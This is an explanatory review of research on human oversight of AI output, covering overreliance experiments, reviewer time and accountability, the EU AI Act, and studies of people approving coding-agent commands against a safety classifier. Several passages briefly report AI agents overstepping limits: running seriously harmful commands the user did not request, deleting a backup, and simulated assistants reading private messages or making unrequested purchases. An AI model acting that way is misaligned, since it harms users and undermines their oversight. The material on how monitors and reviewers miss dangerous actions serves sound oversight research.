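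The AI's error rate is a bigger obstacle to applying the results. The AI was wrong about half the time, so a person who received feedback would soon learn to distrust it. If a system is wrong once in 50 cases, feedback will mostly reward the reviewer for agreeing and could make them less watchful. The wrong answers in the experiments were also unusually tempting because they matched people's own first guess.

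Each puzzle fitted on one screen and contained everything needed to solve it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would review a 30-page report, where a motivated reviewer may not know which page to check.

### Whether "System 3" adds anything

Shaw and Nave interpret their results with a new theory that adds System 3, or artificial cognition, to fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). System 3 works outside the brain and can support a person's thinking or replace it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

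Older theories cover most of what the experiments measured. Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and it fits the commission errors in Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias. Under Chaiken's sufficiency threshold, people may do this because the AI's answer makes them confident enough to stop thinking. The rise in confidence in Study 1 fits that explanation.

Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to particular errors, while cognitive surrender is a broader disposition to stop deliberating altogether. But they measure surrender by a particular error: giving the AI's wrong answer after consulting it. Someone who consulted the AI, thought for two minutes and settled on its wrong answer of 10 cents would count as having surrendered.

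They also argue that Study 3 can help distinguish surrender from a rule of thumb such as "the AI is usually right". Feedback should weaken the rule by exposing the AI's errors. Deference did fall considerably, as the older account predicts, but the remaining deference could be either surrender or a rule that people had not fully abandoned.

The new theory does draw attention to the possibility that a person may ask the AI before forming any view, leaving no intuition for deliberation to correct. Testing this would require recording what people think before they open the chat. Until someone does, "cognitive surrender" is a useful name for a strong form of overreliance, but the experiments give little reason to think a third system is needed to explain it.

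### More time where the AI is unsure

If time helps only when people use it, an organisation has to decide where people are most likely to use it well. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* by asking people to predict whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw facts about the student and an AI prediction, and had been told the AI was 85% accurate.

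In the first experiment, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The researchers reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have helped people reject errors they could recognise, without making them more suspicious in general. The evidence for the trend is modest, since each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit.

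Like cognitive forcing, extra time can lower overall accuracy if the AI is rarely wrong, because people may reject more right answers than wrong ones. Rastogi and colleagues prove that if extra time helps on low-confidence cases and hurts on high-confidence ones, the best policy is to give the high-confidence cases the minimum time and the low-confidence cases the rest.

An experiment tested this policy on 479 people. Some had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Others had the same average time, divided equally or at random. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

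| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Equal time | 36.4% |
| Random time | 36.2% |
| More time where the AI was unsure | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% |
| No AI | 61.8% |

Extra time had almost no effect unless people were also told why they had it. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's confidence without a change in time, so the confidence label alone may have caused the whole effect. Even with the best arrangement, people were far less accurate on these cases than people who had never seen the AI's prediction. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, between 61% and 62%.

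As a side effect of the policy, people who got more time on doubtful cases without an explanation agreed with the AI less often on the confident ones. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was because they came only with its weaker predictions.

### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found a clearer effect of time pressure than Shaw and Nave did. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

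In an experiment with 316 people, a time limit raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among those who saw the AI's recommendation at the start, but only from 36% to 44% among those who first gave their own answer. Study 2 may have shown no such increase because people had to spend part of their 30 seconds asking for advice, or because they already followed most faulty answers even without a time limit.

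The timer also had benefits. Among people who saw the recommendation at the start, it cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, while their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. At those speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in the 20-minute session with the timer and about 16 without it. The faster pace makes sense if untreated patients are the main concern, but not if a wrong medicine is fatal.

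An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people can get into the habit of hurrying. The timer switched on and off every five minutes. People who started without the timer worked faster after they had experienced it, even when it was off again. A reviewer who has just cleared a backlog may likewise keep up the pace after the need has passed.

The best use of time may also depend on the reviewer. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were right 55% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. For everyone else, answering first took longer and brought no clear gain in accuracy. The researchers explored this pattern after the fact, so it needs a separate test.

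### Dividing an hour among 30 outputs

Outside the laboratory, the time a reviewer can spend on each item often depends on workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that when the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes exceeds the reviewers' available time, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get a less thorough review. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

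To compare ways of dividing the time, an organisation needs some idea of how quickly reviewers find errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, which the military developed for finding ships and submarines. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is:

P(found) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. Each minute of searching adds less than the one before.

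Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes to check 30 outputs. Six are risky, each with a 50% chance of containing an error, and 24 are routine, each with a 5% chance. The batch contains 4.2 errors on average. If κ is two minutes, the expected number of missed errors is as follows.

| | Minutes per risky output | Minutes per routine output | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 1.55 |
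| Half the hour on risky outputs | 5 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| The whole hour on risky outputs | 10 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Half the hour on risky outputs, but the reviewer stops after 2 minutes | 2 of the 5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Half the hour on "risky" outputs, but all 30 are equally risky | 5 | 1.25 | 1.87 |

Giving the six risky outputs half the hour prevents about 40% of the misses that would occur under an equal split. The optimum, about 5.7 minutes for each risky output and 1.1 for each routine one, is slightly better, at 0.87 misses. With that split, every output has the same remaining chance of containing an unnoticed error, so moving a minute from one to another would not help.

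The last two rows show when the plan does worse than an equal split. This happens if the reviewer looks at a risky output for two minutes, feels satisfied and moves on, because the routine outputs lose time that no other output gains. Study 2 had the same problem. The plan also does worse if the risk labels are uninformative, for example because they come from an AI system whose stated confidence is unrelated to its errors.

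The example counts every missed error equally and ignores correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. If an error in a routine output did ten times as much harm as one in a risky output, the equal split would be best. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore argues that priority should depend on the likely harm and the effort review takes, as well as the chance of error. It should also depend on whether a reviewer could fix the problem, since ten minutes spent on an output the reviewer cannot judge are wasted.

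Reviewers also decide how long to spend checking based on how often they think the AI is wrong. Lijo tested how a mistaken belief about the error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked the figures in short financial briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. A human reviewer may behave differently, but in Lijo's model anyone who overestimates the AI's accuracy will work faster and miss more errors.

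Measuring a system's true error rate takes a lot of checking. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours. Checking is then no longer worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a system is that reliable, someone would have to audit 352 of its drafts and find no errors.

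## Accountability: the simulated-flight experiment and its successors

An organisation can also motivate reviewers by telling them they will have to explain their decisions to someone. Psychologists call this accountability, and distinguish it from responsibility, which is a duty to do a task. A hiring manager is responsible for choosing good applicants, and accountable to anyone entitled to ask how they chose. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who expect to explain a decision will think harder about the evidence. The best-known test of this with an automated aid used a simulated flight.

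### The simulated flight

Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered a red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and told the students what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were, so they could check any prompt by looking at another part of the screen.

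In an experiment without accountability, 80 students each faced 100 events, and half of the students had the aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | – |
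| All events handled correctly (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Missing an event is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error. The aid was useful overall, because the students gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about six on events where the aid failed. But only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

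Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This suggests that giving students back some responsibility might prevent these errors, though the correlations don't prove that off-loading caused them.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, three simpler remedies made no significant difference to either kind of error: adding a co-pilot, displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, and telling students in training that they must verify every instruction. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made an average of 2.6 commission errors, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they made as many omission errors as everyone else.

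Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Other students were accountable for different aspects of the task, or for nothing. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) report in *Check the box!* that accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, and that students in these groups checked the aid more and made better decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both kinds of error.

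The fall in omission errors is stronger evidence that students checked the gauges than the fall in commission errors. A student can avoid commission errors just by distrusting every instruction, but has to look at the gauges to catch a problem the aid doesn't flag. Similarly, a human reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem that isn't in an AI system's report.

### Professional pilots

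The same group had less success with pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots trained on modern computerised cockpits and found that telling them they were accountable did not significantly affect their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had also found less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

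Airline pilots already answer to employers, regulators and passengers for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. The link with felt accountability came from an analysis after the fact and may not be causal, since a careful pilot may both feel accountable and double-check the instruments. The pilots are probably a better guide than the students for an organisation that employs professional reviewers, because professionals such as doctors and auditors already know they are accountable.

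### When having to answer deepens thought

Accountability does not always make people think more carefully. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when it reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought under four conditions:

- People learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion.
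- They do not know what the audience thinks.
- The audience is interested in how they decide, rather than only in the result.
- They regard the audience's questions as legitimate.

The first two conditions remove easier options. Someone who knows what the boss thinks can save effort by agreeing, and someone who has already taken a position can defend it. If neither is possible, the person has to anticipate a critic's objections and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism.

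In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, he said, people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Conformity also occurs outside student experiments. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

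The timing matters because a person who has committed to a decision has something to defend. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people became more defensive and put more into a failing course of action. A human reviewer who has approved three sections of an AI's report may explain away an error in the fourth if admitting it would cast doubt on the first three.

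Thinking harder can also lead to errors. Tetlock and Mellers cite findings that accountability can make people more easily distracted by information of little relevance and more susceptible to plausible but false reasoning. Both are serious problems in reviewing long AI answers. An accountable reviewer may try to consider every detail, including the padding, and may accept a well-made false argument because they can repeat it if asked to justify their decision.

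The benefits also depend on the task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not help on politically charged tasks or tasks where chance played a large part, and sometimes made performance worse, though certain kinds did help in some settings.

### Process and outcome accountability

Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for whether it turned out well. Tetlock and Mellers explain in their advice on managing intelligence analysts that either kind can fail.

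Holding people accountable for outcomes punishes them for bad luck and encourages them to manipulate the score. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose every year, so they changed the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to keep the increases steady. An AI reviewer scored on errors that surface later could reject anything unusual or volunteer for the easy cases.

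Process accountability can become a formality when people learn what inspectors look at and focus on appearing rigorous. A log with "sources checked" beside every output may reflect only a habit of ticking the box. Checking outcomes helps detect this. Planted errors provide outcomes that don't depend on bad luck, because the organisation knows in advance which outputs are wrong and whether the reviewer could have found the fault.

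Pressure to avoid one kind of mistake can also change people's thresholds without improving their judgement. Tetlock and Mellers describe three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the others set their thresholds elsewhere. In signal detection terms, they have the same sensitivity (d′) but different criteria (c). An organisation that punishes only false approvals should expect its reviewers to protect themselves by rejecting more, without judging any better.

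### Two prompts for a reviewer

These conditions lead to quite different messages for someone reviewing an AI-written report. The first appears before the reviewer opens it:

> After you decide, a colleague from another team who has no view on this report may ask how you reached your decision. They will ask what you checked, what you checked it against and what you could not check. They ask about approvals and rejections equally often, to find weaknesses in our review process.

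The second appears after the reviewer has clicked "approve":

> The head of department wants this report to go out today. Enter your name and explain why you were right to approve it. You will answer for any errors.

With the first prompt, reviewers cannot tell which decision would please the colleague, so their safest preparation is to look for both faults and good reasons to approve. They should then approve fewer wrong reports and about as many right ones, which would raise d′. This should help only with claims they have the knowledge, time and sources to check. Reviews will probably take longer.

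The second prompt comes too late to improve the decision, and reviewers will mostly look for reasons to support it. Once they have seen the message a few times, they will know what the head of department wants before they start reading. They will then probably approve more of both the correct and incorrect reports, with little change in d′. If the head of department were known for punishing mistakes, reviewers would reject more of both, and the false approval rate would fall even though nobody's judgement had improved.

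A trial could test these predictions by planting errors in half the reports. The two prompts differ in timing, audience, focus and legitimacy, so researchers would have to vary these separately to find out which matter. Someone would also have to follow up on some decisions. The threat of questions may be enough in a single experiment, but at work people will notice if no one ever asks them any.

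### Experiments with newer systems

Kupfer and colleagues based an experiment on the elaboration likelihood model and found no benefit from accountability. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as hiring professionals. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that scored each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

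A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that such systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Control | Error warning | Responsibility |
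|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The third group felt more responsible than the others, but it did not check significantly more than the control group or choose better applicants. The warning significantly increased checking on some measures. The people who received it did not make better choices either, although they rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did.

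Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility helps when people answer for the process rather than the outcome. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the instructions told the group given responsibility, before the task, to expect questions about their reasoning. Participants also did not know the questioner's views, so the experiment met several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A likelier explanation is that the task was too easy. Every group averaged more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each group, only a fairly large effect was likely to be detected.

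Two other experiments partly support accountability. In Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Wilkins told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Expecting an interview changed how much participants shared and both partners' individual scores, but did not significantly change their combined score.

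Another experiment, in which people classified tissue samples with a faulty AI system and then without it, provides some support for warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt the system's bias. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), changing incentives reduced overreliance among 180 people, but paying people is a different remedy from asking them to explain themselves.

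None of these accountability experiments used a language model, and there is little evidence about accountability when people review language-model output. Named sign-off, in which a reviewer's name goes on the approval, seems not to have been tested on such output in a controlled experiment.

There is slightly more evidence on requiring written reasons, but none of it is strong. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered a prompt about an AI-written plan did not miss significantly fewer planted errors than people who answered no prompt. Reviewers can also take their reasons from the AI's output. In Wen and colleagues' study, one reviewer justified a wrong verdict with statistics the model had made up. That answer would have been enough for a form with the question "Why did you approve this?" It would be better to ask for a source other than the AI's text, such as the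 page of the original document that supports the most important claim.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

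The experiments suggest that awareness helps but is not enough. Teaching students about the bias cut commission errors in the simulated flight by about a third but left omission errors unchanged. In the hiring experiment, a warning about errors increased checking without improving decisions. A company could therefore train its staff on automation bias, as the law encourages, and still have reviewers who miss problems the system does not flag.

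Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's experiment gives reason for caution about such rules, since adding a co-pilot did not reduce errors. People often put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes on a screen. But the co-pilots watched the same display as the pilots and also had to solve arithmetic problems. It is therefore important that the two reviewers work separately. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval before starting has an easy cue to follow.

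The original Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations planning compliance should take the date from the current amended text rather than from older guides.

### Blame for systems that reviewers cannot check

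Making a reviewer accountable can also shield others from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This can protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

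Ben Green raised a related objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, he argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge, and shift responsibility away from those who chose to use the system.

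Workers already face this problem. Workplace Journal's *As AI reshapes hiring HR is left holding the risk* (2026) reports that human resources departments have ended up answerable for hiring decisions shaped by systems they did not design and cannot fully control. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that a person can be formally responsible while relying on the machine in practice.

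The earlier example of 30 outputs and one hour supports the objection. A reviewer who divided the hour as well as possible would still miss an average of 0.87 errors per batch, so a rule that blames the reviewer for every missed error would regularly punish someone who had done nothing wrong. The same would be true for a person who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions in a day.

One reply is that relieving reviewers of responsibility has its own dangers. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings worries that computer systems can weaken their users' sense of moral agency, and is especially concerned about military systems. The simulated-flight experiment gives this some support, since the students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made the most errors.

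Process accountability addresses part of Elish's objection because it asks reviewers to answer only for what they could do. "I had two minutes and could not check the dosage" should be an acceptable answer, and the organisation should have to act on it. This works only if reviewers can refuse to approve what they cannot check and nobody later uses their honest answers against them. Otherwise, reviewers will learn to give answers that protect themselves.

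Green proposes putting the burden on institutions. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should be able to examine and reject that case. For AI review, the evidence could come from a trial with planted errors, in which reviewers have the same time and tools they will have on the job. If capable reviewers miss most of the errors under those conditions, the people who set the conditions should answer for the result.

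## Approving the actions of coding agents: a study with 1,053 testers

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a trial with planted errors. The trial tested people who approve the actions of a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

### What a permission prompt shows

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, concludes that a package is missing and prepares a command to install it. Before the command runs, the agent pauses and shows it in a permission prompt. The programmer can allow the command once, allow all similar commands in future, or refuse. A long task may involve dozens of these prompts.

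Approving an action differs from reviewing code because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, an action's effects may never appear in the finished code. A programmer could read every line without learning that the agent had deleted a backup.

The prompt may also give the programmer very little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and the files they work on. In 31 of them, a prompt displayed a command without making its effects clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. Even a motivated programmer who sees only that line can't take the central route without opening the script. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

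Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue or habit rather than growing trust in the agent.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

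Anthropic also tested auto mode on the commands. In this mode, a classifier, rather than the user, decides which actions to allow and which to block. A classifier is a model that sorts things into categories. The results below come from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
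| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers would also have been a poor backup for the classifier, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report assigning the number of prompts at random. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start. To rule this out, researchers could have every tester answer 60 prompts and randomly place the dangerous command near the beginning or the end.

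Fatigue would not be the main problem even if it caused the whole decline, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. Shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. It is therefore unclear whether those who saw the command late were worse at telling unsafe commands from safe ones or only more inclined to approve any command.

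The testers also had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The elaboration likelihood model predicts less scrutiny under those conditions. But they may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in customers leaving agents to run for longer. It published these figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be chance, but an independent study of programmers working on their own projects would be better evidence of how much people miss in ordinary use.

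The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

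### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also reduced the number of prompts they saw by writing a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

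Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the rejection rate also depends on how many plans need changing, so equal scrutiny could produce both figures. For example, people who caught 75% of the plans and commands that needed changing, and rejected no others, would reject 39% of plans if 52% needed changing and 3% of commands if 4% did.

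Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. A user may reject a competent plan because it reminded them of a requirement they had forgotten to mention. Changing a plan disrupts little because the work hasn't begun, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. To find out whether people examine plans more carefully, researchers would need to plant comparable errors in plans and commands and compare how many of each people catch.

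People can also become less strict about larger decisions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. A pull request is a set of code changes that someone has to approve before it becomes part of a project. As reviewers gained experience with the agents' pull requests, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, and the agents' pull requests did not get smaller.

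The paper interprets this as habituation. Reviewers may also have learned which kinds of agent work they could trust, in which case approving more would be reasonable. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations without a record of which approved changes turned out to be faulty.

### Why people miss rare faults

Nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless, which makes the dangerous ones harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and his colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated baggage X-rays. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was about four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

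*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also become less willing to report a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. The equivalent for someone approving commands would be a shorter look and a stronger leaning towards approval. Attention may also drift away from the task, an explanation that Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people.

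People also seem to track how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes players who looked for 78 kinds of banned item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. A programmer who has learned to spot commands that delete files may likewise miss one that publishes a private document.

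The comparison is limited because an airport screener has to find an object in a cluttered picture, while a programmer has to understand a line of text in plain view. The visual-search experiments make it likely that rarity hurts command review too, but they do not show by how much.

Several obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers made people wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Neither method eliminated the effect. Recording people on video improved detection overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. The evidence on having two people search is mixed.

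A more successful approach is to make targets less rare. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven changes, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, so part of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to report a target.

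A period of frequent targets can improve detection even after targets become rare again. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners checked five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners got better at finding them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

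### Planted errors in airport screening

Many countries require airports to use a planted-error system called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. Supervisors use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the search itself. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-shaped figures. Each student completed 250 ordinary trials twice, once with 50 additional trials that gave feedback and once without. A target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. For about half the students, the additional trials all contained a target and were scattered among the ordinary ones. The other students did the additional trials in a single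 block halfway through, and half of those trials contained a target. Both versions helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students seem to have become better at finding targets rather than more willing to report them.

However, when students had to look for both T and O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted trials. Further experiments suggested that planted trials work by making a target seem more common, which draws people's eyes to things that resemble it. If the same applies to coding agents, planting only commands that delete files will mostly help people notice deletions. The planted commands should therefore cover the kinds of harm an organisation is worried about, including the rare ones.

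Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A reviewer who learns to recognise the fakes will score well without getting better at catching real errors. Planted errors are also not always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

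### What 10 planted errors can reveal

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough idea of how many faults a reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer catches a share p of n planted errors. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares, gives a range of underlying catch rates that are compatible with the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Here are the ranges for a reviewer who catches 80% of the planted errors and one who catches 60%.

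| Planted errors | Catches 80% | Catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 31% to 83% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 50% to 69% |

With 10 planted errors, the first reviewer might be excellent or might miss half of all faults, and the second could easily be better. With 100, the plausible ranges for their catch rates no longer overlap. If an organisation retrains anyone who catches fewer than seven out of ten, its decisions will often reflect chance.

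At one planted error per working day, collecting 100 for a single reviewer takes about five months, and the reviewer's habits or the agent may change in that time. A team of ten can collect 100 in two weeks, but the result describes the team as a whole, not each member. The Anthropic trial has the same limitation because each tester saw only one planted command. It gives a fairly precise group average, between about 12% and 16%, but cannot show whether a few testers were consistently careful or all of them occasionally caught a command by chance.

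Planting errors more often gives faster results but may make reviewers more watchful. The measured rate would then apply only while the planting continues. The organisation should also track how often reviewers refuse ordinary requests. Since nearly all of those are safe, a sharp rise in refusals would suggest that reviewers had become stricter rather than more discerning.

### Asking each time or setting rules in advance

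People do better when prompts are easier to understand and unwanted actions are more common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

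One group of testers approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including every one that overreached, to the user. People in a third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Ask each time | AI model filters first | User's own rules |
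|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
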